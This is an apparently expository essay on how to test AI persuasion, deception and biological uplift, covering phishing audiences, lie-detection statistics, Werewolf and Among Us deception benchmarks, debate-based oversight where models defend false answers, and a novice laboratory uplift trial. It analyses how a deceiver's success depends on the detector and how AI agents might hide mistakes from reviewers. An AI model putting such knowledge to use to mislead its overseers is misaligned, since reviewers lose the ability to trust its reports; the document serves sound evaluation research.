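Phishing messages try to trick people into revealing passwords, opening harmful files or sending money. A phishing test is a persuasion test in which believing the message can harm the person, and the result depends on the audience in much the same way. Older adults, general users and trained staff differ both in judgement and in the protections around them, so a fair comparison has to separate the two.

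| Audience | Protections around the person | Outcome that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Older adults | Perhaps a relative or bank that questions an unusual payment | The share who would lose money, and how much |
| General users | Ordinary spam filters | The share who hand over a password or payment |
| Trained staff | Company filters, a way to report messages, and approval rules for payments | Whether anyone falls for it before a colleague reports it |

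Testers shouldn't assume that older people are the easiest to persuade. In Gallegos and colleagues' study, older participants reacted more negatively to an AI label than to a human one, which suggests that age can make people warier of some sources. Savings, experience with computers and living alone may matter more than age, so they are worth recording.

For individuals, the average success rate is a reasonable measure of the danger, because each victim loses their own money. A company is different because one mistake may be enough. Suppose that 2% of trained staff fall for a message, an invented figure. If the attacker sends it to 100 of them and they decide independently, the chance that at least one falls for it is

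1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

Now suppose that another 10% report the message, that people open it one after another, and that the security team deletes every copy as soon as the first report arrives. The attack then succeeds only if someone falls for it before anyone reports it, and the chance of that is about

2% ÷ (2% + 10%) ≈ 17%.

The staff are equally easy to fool in both calculations. A phishing test that counts only clicks would not show the difference, so testers should also record whether and when staff report the messages.

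Testers also need to include legitimate messages, because a person who deletes every email will never fall for a scam but can't do their job. The same problem arises with a defender who protects servers by disconnecting them all. A fair test of an audience's strength measures how well the audience distinguishes harmful messages from legitimate ones.

To measure what AI adds, the tester should randomly assign people within each audience to receive either AI-written or human-written messages, and give both writers the same information. All three audiences should get the same type of message. If staff receive a fake invoice and older adults receive a fake message from a grandchild, the tester can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the strength of the audience or the quality of the story. To avoid putting participants on guard, the tester can get their consent for a broader study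 of email habits, using harmless links, collecting no real passwords, and explaining the test fully afterwards.

### The other side and repeated conversations

Voters in a real campaign usually hear from both sides. An experiment that gives only one side a chatbot measures what happens when the other side doesn't respond, so it resembles a hacking test on an undefended network.

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found that people's opinions shifted more after talking to a chatbot that opposed their view than after talking to either of the other two types it tested. But each conversation was with a single chatbot. If people heard two chatbots argue opposite sides, the effects might cancel out, or the side with the better evidence might have an advantage.

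A trial could randomly assign people to a neutral conversation, a chatbot for the proposal, a chatbot against it, or both chatbots in random order. Suppose the supporting chatbot alone moves people by +10 points and the opposing one alone by −8. If the effects add up, people who talk to both will move by +2. If they move by −4 instead, the opposing chatbot works better on people who have already heard the case for the proposal. The one-sided figures are most relevant when only one campaign has access to a strong model, and the two-sided figure when both do.

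Audiences can also become more sceptical with experience. On the first question of Liu, Salvi and colleagues' quiz, people followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than they followed a human's. This lead shrank by about 1 point per question, to roughly 4 points by the tenth, so a test with a single question would have measured Claude only at its most persuasive. The decline was concentrated in questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After participants had stayed confident in a correct answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. There was no such drop with human persuaders.

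Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that warnings could similarly lose their effect as people get used to them. If a chatbot disclosed its aims on every visit, users might soon ignore the disclosure as easily as a cookie notice.

The effects of a single conversation fade too. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. We don't yet know whether repeated conversations on the same subject would maintain the effect or make people tired of the chatbot. A tester could find out by randomly assigning people to one, three or six conversations over several weeks and giving them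 the final survey a month after the last one.

### Whether AI can play the audience

Human participants are expensive, and testing some messages on them is unethical. An AI system that plays the listener would be much cheaper. It could also play a sceptic, a pensioner or a committed voter.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found some evidence that AI can predict how people react to arguments. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. Another model then wrote at least 12 replies at every turn, and the predictor chose one. With open-source models, this made conversations with real people 2.3 points more persuasive. The persuasive effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to 9.

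With leading commercial models, the same method barely helped, changing persuasion by −0.1 points in one study and +0.8 in the next. The researchers suggest that these models' replies may have been too similar for the choice to matter, in which case the predictor may not have been at fault. But a tester comparing the best models has to detect small differences like these.

This predictor also had an advantage that most simulated listeners lack, because it had learned from tens of thousands of real reactions in the same kind of experiment. A general chatbot that someone has asked to play a sceptical voter has had no such training. It also differs from human listeners in ways that could distort a test:

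- It may know too much. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' experiments, listeners could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive. An AI listener that recognises a false statistic would reject arguments that work on people.
- It reads everything. A person may skim a 294-word reply or stop answering.
- It may share the persuader's tastes. If the same model writes the argument and judges it, it may reward a style that it would have used itself.

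Before relying on simulated listeners, a tester should check whether they reproduce the results of human trials, including the differences between audiences. For example, a simulation of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment should show almost no effect from an AI label and a large effect from revealing the chatbot's instructions. It is better to use trials that can't be in the listener's training data, because a model may have been trained on reports of published results.

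A simulation can rank messages correctly and still misjudge how much they persuade people. Suppose three messages move real people by 12, 6 and 3 points, and simulated people by 24, 12 and 6. The correlation is perfect, but every estimate is twice the true value. Such a simulation would be useful for choosing which of 50 instructions to test on people, but a company couldn't use it to determine whether a model had reached a danger threshold. Evaluators should still use human participants for that decision.

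### Audiences who can ignore the message

Participants in these experiments agreed to talk to a chatbot for pay. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues let people leave after two turns without losing their fee, and most stayed much longer. That shows the conversations were engaging once they started, but it doesn't show that many people would begin one with a political campaign for free. The researchers also doubt that people would sustain such demanding discussions outside a survey.

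A rough estimate of a campaign's effect has to include attention:

average effect on everyone the campaign contacts = share who engage × average effect on those who engage.

If a chatbot moves the people who talk to it by an average of 12 points, but only 1% of the people it contacts talk to it (an invented figure), the average effect on everyone it contacts is 0.12 points. If it contacts a million people, 10,000 of them still move by an average of 12 points. This could matter in a very close election, or if the 10,000 include the people a scammer is looking for.

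OpenAI's October 2026 report on two influence campaigns gives some idea of how hard it is to get attention. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Iranian operators used the chatbot to write batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies. The same operators used seven fake journalist identities to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The Russian operators created fake leaked documents, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that stories placed in established outlets seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did.

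These campaigns are weak evidence about how persuasive AI is. Likes and views measure attention, and even a fact-check shows only that a claim spread, not that people believed it. The operators also used ChatGPT largely to speed up traditional methods, and real people who didn't know who employed them apparently produced much of the material from the Russians' fake research centre. Social media comments are also a less persuasive format than conversation. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' experiments, talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

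The outlets did give the Iranian campaign an audience that was already reading, which a laboratory test also provides. A test that pays people for their attention therefore skips the step of getting an audience, much as an assumed-compromise test skips the break-in. That suits some threats, because an employee has to read messages from their manager, and someone who already uses a chatbot every day doesn't need to be persuaded to open it.

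For other threats, testers should measure attention separately from persuasion. A single trial that randomly offers people a conversation and then surveys everyone would rarely work. If 1% accept, the effect averaged over everyone offered a conversation is 0.12 points, and people's answers typically vary by 20 points, then the trial would need more than 400,000 people in each group to detect the effect reliably. It is more practical to make an unpaid offer to many people, count how many accept, and then randomly give those who accept either a persuasive conversation or a neutral one. The tester then learns how many people engage and how far the persuasive chatbot shifts the views of people who would have talked to it anyway.

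## Testing deception by choosing the detector

Success at deception depends on both the deceiver and the detector, because a lie that fools a tired reviewer may fail against one who checks the records.

The tester also has to include honest statements, just as a phishing test has to include legitimate emails. Otherwise, a detector could get a perfect score by labeling every statement deceptive.

### Hits, false alarms and the cut-off

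The hit rate is the share of lies that the detector calls lies. The false alarm rate is the share of honest statements that it calls lies. The deceiver's success rate is 100% minus the hit rate. Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure of the detector's skill, called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate).

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) = 0, z(80%) ≈ 0.84 and z(5%) ≈ −1.64. A detector that guesses has a d′ of 0.

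Suppose that three judges hear the same deceiver. (The rates are invented.)

| Judge | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Deceiver's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 30% | 5% | −0.52 + 1.64 = 1.12 | 70% |
| Suspicious | 80% | 39% | 0.84 + 0.28 = 1.12 | 20% |
| Better | 80% | 10% | 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 | 20% |

The trusting and suspicious judges are equally good at telling lies from truths, although the deceiver fools the trusting one three and a half times as often. In the theory behind d′, each statement gives a judge some impression of dishonesty, and the impressions from lies and from truths form two overlapping bell curves. The distance between their peaks is d′. The judge picks a cut-off and calls everything above it a lie. A suspicious judge has a lower cut-off, which catches more lies but also mislabels more honest statements.

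The position of the cut-off has its own measure:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)].

The bias score is 1.08 for the trusting judge and −0.28 for the suspicious one. *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation* explains that a positive value means a bias towards belief. Wright, Berry and Bird (2013) use the same formula in *Deceptively simple* but describe the signs the wrong way round, so it is worth checking the signs before comparing studies.

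Small tests are a problem for d′ because a detector may catch every lie, and z(100%) is infinite. The financial exploitation study, which showed each participant 12 videos, replaced rates of 100% and 0% with 99% and 1%. That choice alone sets the maximum d′, the score of a perfect judge, at 4.65. The formula also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Testers can check this by asking judges how confident they are, because the ratings show how both rates change as the cut-off moves.

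### When lies are rare

Suppose that 5% of statements are lies. Out of 1,000 statements, the better judge catches 40 of the 50 lies but also accuses 95 of the 950 honest speakers. Only

40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

of the judge's accusations are right. If half of the statements were lies, 89% would be.

The percentage of correct judgments is not a useful measure here, because the better judge is right about 895 of the 1,000 statements, while someone who called every statement honest would be right about 950. *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* used d′ instead because lies made up only 25% of the trials in two of its experiments.

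A judge who wants to make fewer false accusations can raise the cut-off. With the same d′ of 2.12 and a false alarm rate of 1%, the better judge would catch about 42% of lies, and about 69% of the accusations would be right. But the deceiver's success rate would rise from 20% to 58%. A deceiver therefore benefits when lies are rare, even against a skilled detector, if false accusations are harmful enough to make the detector cautious.

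### How well people and AI systems detect lies

People are much worse at detecting lies than the judges in the example. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged lies and truths without special training or equipment. On average, people were right 54% of the time. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths, and their mean d′ was 0.24. No group of judges averaged more than 73% correct.

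The studies differed mainly in where people put the cut-off. Groups that were better at recognising lies tended to be worse at recognising truths. Wright and colleagues found a typical d′ of 0.24 in a competition where 51 people took turns lying about their opinions and judging each other for £50 prizes. But their participants called only 47% of statements true, compared with about 56% in Bond and DePaulo's studies. The competition may have made people more suspicious without making them better at telling lies from truths.

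Even these results may overstate people's ability to detect lies, because the experimenters asked them to look for lies. According to Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people believe what they hear unless something triggers suspicion. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) gives an example from psychology experiments, where a research assistant often poses as another participant. The real participants almost never suspect it, so their accuracy is close to zero. Once something makes people suspicious, they catch more lies but also disbelieve more true statements, so their overall accuracy stays about the same.

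Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, disagree about suspicion because distrust made people in their experiments less accurate about both lies and truths. Levine doubts that this result is robust, partly because the effect was far larger than in earlier studies. He also points out that some people seem honest when they lie, while others seem shifty when they tell the truth. In an experiment with only a few speakers, distrust can therefore appear to help or hurt accuracy depending on who they are. A tester with one AI model faces a similar problem and should use many topics and situations, since the model may lie convincingly in some and badly in others.

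People detect lies better when they have evidence. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports accuracy of around 70% for structured methods, such as interviews in which the questioner reveals evidence strategically. If people are equally accurate about lies and truths, 70% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.05, close to that of the trusting and suspicious judges.

AI detectors that read short statements are no better than untrained people. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested four language models on 700 statements, such as hotel reviews and denials of cheating. In half of the runs, the models could look up passages from the main works on one of seven theories of deception. Accuracy was 54.5% with the theories and 54.6% without. But the models called between 32% and 88% of the statements true, depending on the theory.

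If half of the statements were lies and accuracy was the same with both theories, the liars succeeded about 28% of the time with one theory and 84% with the other. A tester could get either figure for the same lies by changing what the detector reads beforehand. Larger models may not solve the problem, since *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that they were not notably more accurate.

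### Among Us and Werewolf

Researchers often test deception by having AI models play social deduction games. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, who eliminate someone each night. During the day, all the players discuss who the werewolves are and vote to remove a suspect. Among Us is similar, with impostors hiding among a crew that has tasks to complete.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran about 31,000 games of Werewolf between ten leading models from early 2026. Each game had two werewolves and six other players, two of whom had special powers. A model's raw win rate would depend partly on which roles it was given, so the researchers estimated each model's contribution in each role. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash ranked highest, with positive contributions both as werewolves and as their opponents. GPT-5 mini had negative contributions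 in every role.

These ratings are relative to the other nine models. If every model improved equally at lying and at detecting lies, the ratings might not change, even though the werewolves would have become much more dangerous to a human listener.

*Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) also criticizes ratings among AI players because they can't be compared with human performance. Its researchers instead used a single AI detector as a reference opponent. They gave it transcripts of human games and AI games and compared how well it identified the guilty players in each. The comparison is fair only if the detector reads both kinds of transcript equally well. Testers could check this by measuring its false alarm rate separately for innocent humans and innocent AI players.

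A win is weak evidence of deception. An impostor in the game Among Us may win because its opponents vote foolishly, or lose despite lying well. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) examined 1,100 games between AI agents and found that they deceived mostly by being evasive, and less often by lying outright. They deceived more under social pressure, but this rarely improved their chances of winning.

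How a tester defines a lie therefore matters. *Telling FIBS* (2026) includes a collection of statements from Among Us, labelled by an AI judge that knew what each player knew. The collection excludes statements that mislead without making a false claim. This makes the labels cleaner, but a detector that does well on the collection may still miss the evasions that Milkowski found more common.

*WOLF* (2025) aims to test whether the ability to deceive grows faster than the ability to detect deception. It scores the two abilities separately and tracks how players' suspicions change over the rounds. A convincing answer requires testing old and new deceivers against the same set of old and new detectors, as with AI attackers and defenders in hacking tests.

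### Debates with weaker and stronger judges

In a debate test, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides who is right. The debater defending the false answer tries to deceive the judge while an opponent points out the errors. AI safety researchers study debate mainly as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do, but the same experiments show how much a deceiver's success depends on the judge.

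In experiments from 2023 and 2024, judges were more accurate after a debate than after talking to a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half of the time, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). Those experiments mostly compared a few models. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) then varied the strength of the debaters and the judge separately. According to the summary of its results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate was the one of four games that gave the weaker side the best chance of overseeing a model that was stronger by a given amount. The same summary reports that the chance fell in all four games as the overseen model got stronger.

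*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) kept the debaters the same and changed the judge. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 questions about obscure science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. The table shows how often judges picked the true answer.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | False side's success rate |
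|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| Human participants | 41.3% | 57.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% | 52.5% |

Opus 4.5's success at defending falsehoods ranged from 4% to 53%. The paper's title is about improvement, and people did improve the most, but they ended up less accurate than all the large AI judges, which probably already knew many of the answers. Final accuracy is what matters for choosing a detector, even though the change in accuracy is the relevant measure of whether debate is useful.

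The human figures need careful interpretation. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic, which left plenty of room for improvement. The debate group's accuracy rose by 16 points, while the accuracy of participants who talked to a single adviser fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group had started about 10 points lower by chance, so it finished only 9 points ahead.

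A judge's starting beliefs can matter more than which model it is. When Carro and colleagues instructed GPT-5.2 to hold a false belief about the topic in half of the runs, the false side's success rate rose from 9.6% to 47.5%. The instruction may exaggerate the effect, since the model may have been role-playing the belief. Still, a tester should report both which model was the judge and what it knew and believed before the debate.

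Several judges can make a stronger detector than one. Combining human judges' votes, with more weight for confident judges, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate brought no improvement. A panel of copies of one model is a poor substitute for independent reviewers. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, requiring a consensus reduced accuracy from 49% to 44%, because judges tended to follow the majority even when it was wrong.

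The best format may also depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step. With one pair of advisers, the collaborative format improved the weakest judge's performance by 6.3% on average but reduced that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The researchers excluded a second pair because the judges' ability made no significant difference there, so the pattern needs replication. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that a format chosen with one judge suits the others.

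### What the detector sees and may do

Most of the differences above come from choices that a tester makes before the deceiver says anything.

Letting the detector observe more of the speaker's behaviour helps less than one might expect. In Bond and DePaulo's review, people who watched silent video did little better than chance, but those who read transcripts did about as well as those who watched video with sound. A text-only test of an AI system therefore isn't necessarily easier for the deceiver than a spoken one. Access to facts probably matters more. Levine argues that people outside the laboratory catch lies by checking statements against what they know or can find out, which most experiments don't allow.

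The tester should decide whether to give the detector the records it would have in real use. For an AI agent that reports on its own work, those might be the files it changed and the commands it ran. *Lies We Can See* (2026) moves the game Among Us into Minecraft, where players can watch each other and compare what someone did with what they later say. Detectors of AI deception can also use evidence that no human liar provides, such as the model's internal activity. A result against that kind of detector is weak evidence of how well the model would deceive a customer reading its messages.

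Letting the detector ask questions helps only if the questions are good. Bond and DePaulo found that people who talked to a liar were not significantly better at detection than people who only observed. In Carro and colleagues' study, human judges could question the single adviser but still didn't improve. Structured interviews seem to help, so a tester should either train the questioner or report that the questioner was untrained.

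A warning mostly moves the detector's cut-off, much as it can make an audience warier of persuasion. Whether the detector has to judge honesty or isn't thinking about it at all may matter more. Asking "Is this a lie?" already warns the detector, so to test an unsuspecting one, the tester has to measure an outcome without mentioning honesty, such as whether a manager approves a false progress report. The tester can then repeat the test with different managers who know that some reports are false.

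Nearly 90% of the groups in Bond and DePaulo's review judged equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines their data partly because of this. An even mix is efficient, because a test with 1,000 statements and 5% lies contains only 50 lies. If the detector catches 40 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its hit rate is about 67% to 89%. Testers who use an even mix can still calculate how many accusations would be right if 5% of statements were lies, as in the example above. But this assumes that the detector keeps the same cut-off when lies are rare, and a person who rarely meets a lie will probably become more trusting. A good compromise is to run most of the test with an even mix and a smaller part with a realistic one, to see how far the cut-off moves.

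Detectors may also learn. People in Bond and DePaulo's review were right 55.9% of the time when they had seen the speaker before, and 52.3% when they hadn't. In Game Arena's poker contests, both players saw each other's cards after every hand, so a model could learn when its opponent bluffed. A deception test can let the detector learn in the same way by revealing the truth after each round. The tester should then report the first and last rounds separately, because an average over 100 rounds would mix the model's results against a stranger with its results against a colleague who knows its habits. If the detector isn't meant to learn, the tester should use a new one for every round or clear its memory between rounds.

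### The ability to deceive and the tendency to deceive

In all of these games and debates, someone gives the model a reason to deceive. The results therefore measure how well a model can deceive, and not how often it would do so on its own. The two combine as follows:

share of conversations with a successful deception = share in which the model tries to deceive × probability of success when it tries.

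If a model tries to deceive in 1% of conversations (an invented figure), it will deceive the trusting judge in 0.7% of all conversations and the suspicious judge in 0.2%.

In Among Us, a high rate of lying among impostors shows mainly that the models followed the rules of the game, and reveals little about their tendency to lie. The models in *Telling FIBS* rarely lied when they played honest crew members. To get examples of crew members lying, the researchers had to replay situations with an added instruction to assert a specific falsehood, which produced all 1,616 examples.

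*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) tries to directly measure a model's tendency to deceive, using harmless questions that do not instruct it to lie. The researchers ask each question in its original form and in a logically reversed one, so that a preference for the word "yes" or "no" cancels out. They score deceptive intention and deceptive behaviour separately, and treat only high scores on both as strong evidence of deception. This caution is sensible because a model can also give a false answer by mistake.

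A model's lies may succeed at a different rate when it is told to lie than when it chooses to. Wright and colleagues note that people who can choose their lies may tell only the ones they can tell confidently. If a model does the same, a test with assigned lies will underestimate how often its chosen lies succeed. As in hacking tests, testers should count refusals separately from failures.

Which measure matters more depends on who might use the model. A scammer will tell it to lie, so the model's own tendency to lie hardly matters unless it refuses. A developer who worries that an AI agent might hide its mistakes needs both measures, and a detector that has the same records, time and suspicions as the people who will review the agent's work.

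## Testing help with biological work by choosing the laboratory and participants

A person who wants to make something dangerous in a laboratory needs knowledge, manual skill, equipment, materials and time. A supplier may also refuse their order, and a colleague or the police may notice what they are doing. Each kind of test includes only some of these obstacles.

| Obstacle | Question-answering test | Planning exercise | Typical laboratory trial |
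|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Yes, in small pieces | Yes, as a whole plan | Yes |
| Hands-on skill | No | No | Yes |
| Equipment | No | On paper | No, the tester supplies it |
| Materials | No | On paper | Partly: the tester supplies them, but participants may have to choose the right ones |
| Time | Minutes or hours | Hours or days | Days or weeks |
| Supplier screening | No | On paper at most | No |
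| Outside detection | No | On paper at most | No |

AI models do very well on question-answering tests. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities, according to METR (2026). Some newer tests are closer to daily laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which a model interprets raw experimental data. But someone else has already done the experiments, so the tasks don't test hands-on work.

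Planning exercises also tend to show large effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a demanding virology experiment with AI as with the internet alone. AISI checked the plans in a laboratory, which is better than asking experts whether they look right. But someone who can write a feasible plan may still be unable to carry it out.

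### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps people carry out biological work by giving novices eight weeks in a real laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025.

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main skills. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions.

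Three core tasks together modelled the work of making a virus, using harmless materials. The study also included a preparatory task in basic measuring and a final measurement task. The researchers told participants what to achieve and left them to work out a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Both groups could use search engines, videos, scientific papers and textbooks. They could read online forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask an expert for help. The researchers also blocked all the AI tools they knew of for the internet group, including AI summaries in search results. The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers off. Every participant had four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment, and the staff who judged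 the results didn't know who was in which group.

| Task | Success with AI | Success with internet only | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparatory task | 82% | 78% | +4 (−9 to +17) |
| First core task | 69% | 55% | +14 (−2 to +28) |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% | −3 (−15 to +9) |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% | +6 (−5 to +18) |
| Final measurement task | 10% | 7% | +4 (−6 to +13) |
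| All three core tasks (main result) | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to +6.9) |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three core tasks. The difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference on any single task.

The strongest sign that AI helped came from the first core task. The AI group finished it about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, which was statistically significant (p = 0.025). But the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for this. If AI had no effect, the chance that at least one of five independent tests would reach the 5% level is

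1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

The researchers also used one-sided tests, which look only for a benefit from AI. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values.

AI looks more helpful when partial progress is counted. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After the trial, they also pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 2.6. This estimate is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The results still suggest that AI helped people start and get further, even though it didn't help more of them finish in eight weeks.

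### What a trial of this size can detect

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed. They chose the trial's size assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Biologists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The work was much harder for novices than any of them expected, and low success rates make differences between the trial's groups hard to detect.

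Suppose that the true success rate is 5% without AI and 20% with it, and that each group has 76 people. The observed difference will vary from trial to trial, with a standard error of

√[(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ 76] ≈ 5.2 percentage points.

With the usual two-sided 5% test, the observed difference has to be at least about 10.5 points to count as significant. The true difference is 15 points, so the observed one will reach 10.5 in about 80% of trials. Statisticians call this percentage the trial's power. Smaller effects are much easier to miss:

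| True success rate without AI | True success rate with AI | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 21% |
| 5% | 15% | 54% |
| 5% | 20% | 80% |
| 5% | 25% | 94% |

A tester would need about 435 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. That is nearly six times as many as Hong and colleagues had, and each person would need weeks of laboratory time.

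Once a trial is over, its result is a better guide than its power to which effects are plausible. The chance of four or fewer successes among the 77 people in the AI group would have been about 1 in 4,000 if their true success rate had been 20%, and about 11% if it had been 10%. So the trial is strong evidence against a rise to 20%, but it can't rule out that AI doubled the success rate from 5% to 10%.

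Doubling the success rate could matter a lot if many people tried. Among 1,000 people with the same skills, equipment and persistence, a rise from 5% to 10% would mean 50 more successes. The trial also can't show what would have happened with more time. People in the AI group were further along on average, and some might have finished in another month.

Testers can get more information from the same number of people by including tasks of different difficulty and recording each step. An easier task can still give an unclear result. A true rise from 55% to 69%, the difference on the first core task, would be statistically significant in only about 40% of trials of this size. Success rates near 50% vary more by chance than rates near 5%, so testers have to weigh the extra successes on an easier task against the extra noise.

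The definition of success also affects the difficulty. On the third core task, the researchers cut the amount of material participants had to produce to a fifth of the original target, partly because they had supplied too little of one ingredient. They did this before anyone knew which group had done better, and they sensibly based the new target on what their own staff could achieve, but it made the task a weaker opponent than they had planned.

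### How much wrong AI advice mattered

The main result applies to models from mid-2025, which made mistakes. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) describe how researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks. They concentrated on the second core task, in which participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method before starting the hands-on work.

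The original figures seemed to show that hands-on skill was the main difficulty. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, Hong and colleagues recorded 56 as requesting the right ones, and only 12 succeeded. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used wrong materials in their last attempt, and another 4 used a method that couldn't work. The remaining 29 had a workable plan, so the calculation becomes

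29/60 × 12/29 ≈ 48% × 41% = 20%.

The first factor is the share of participants who had a workable plan, and the second is the share of those who succeeded. Choosing a plan requires no manual skill, so a better model could help with it directly. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. Those 25 would be 32% of the whole AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group.

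This is probably too optimistic, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. More than half of those with a workable plan still failed, so hands-on skill mattered too. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, so the trial is weak evidence about current models. Repeating the trial with current models would be more informative than arguing about how to extrapolate from 2025.

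Biologists often call hands-on know-how "tacit knowledge" because it is hard to write down. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), SecureBio scientists warn against relying on it for security, because they think the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this view some support, since more than half of the internet group managed the first core task, which the researchers had expected to be hard for novices without a mentor. But fewer than one in ten people in either group completed the whole sequence of three core tasks in the time they had, so inexperience was still a barrier for most novices.

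### Novices and trained scientists

"Novice" covers a wide range of people. Half of the participants in the trial were studying biological subjects, and most were undergraduates. Those who took a reasoning test at the end averaged about 115, on a scale where 100 is typical, and those with higher scores did better on the first core task. The trial might therefore have had even fewer successes with randomly chosen adults and many more with final-year biology students.

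Participants also differ in how well they use AI. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what was going wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. People who used AI more didn't do significantly better on the first core task, but the amount of use wasn't randomly assigned, and people who are struggling may ask more questions.

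AI helped novices more with on-screen tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants who had AI were 4.2 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). Many of the models were the same as those in the laboratory trial or closely related to them, so newer AI can't explain the different results. The results probably differ mostly because the on-screen tasks required no laboratory work.

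The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts took, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of the AI. Testers should probably train participants much more thoroughly if they want to represent a determined attacker, but not if they want to represent a casual user.

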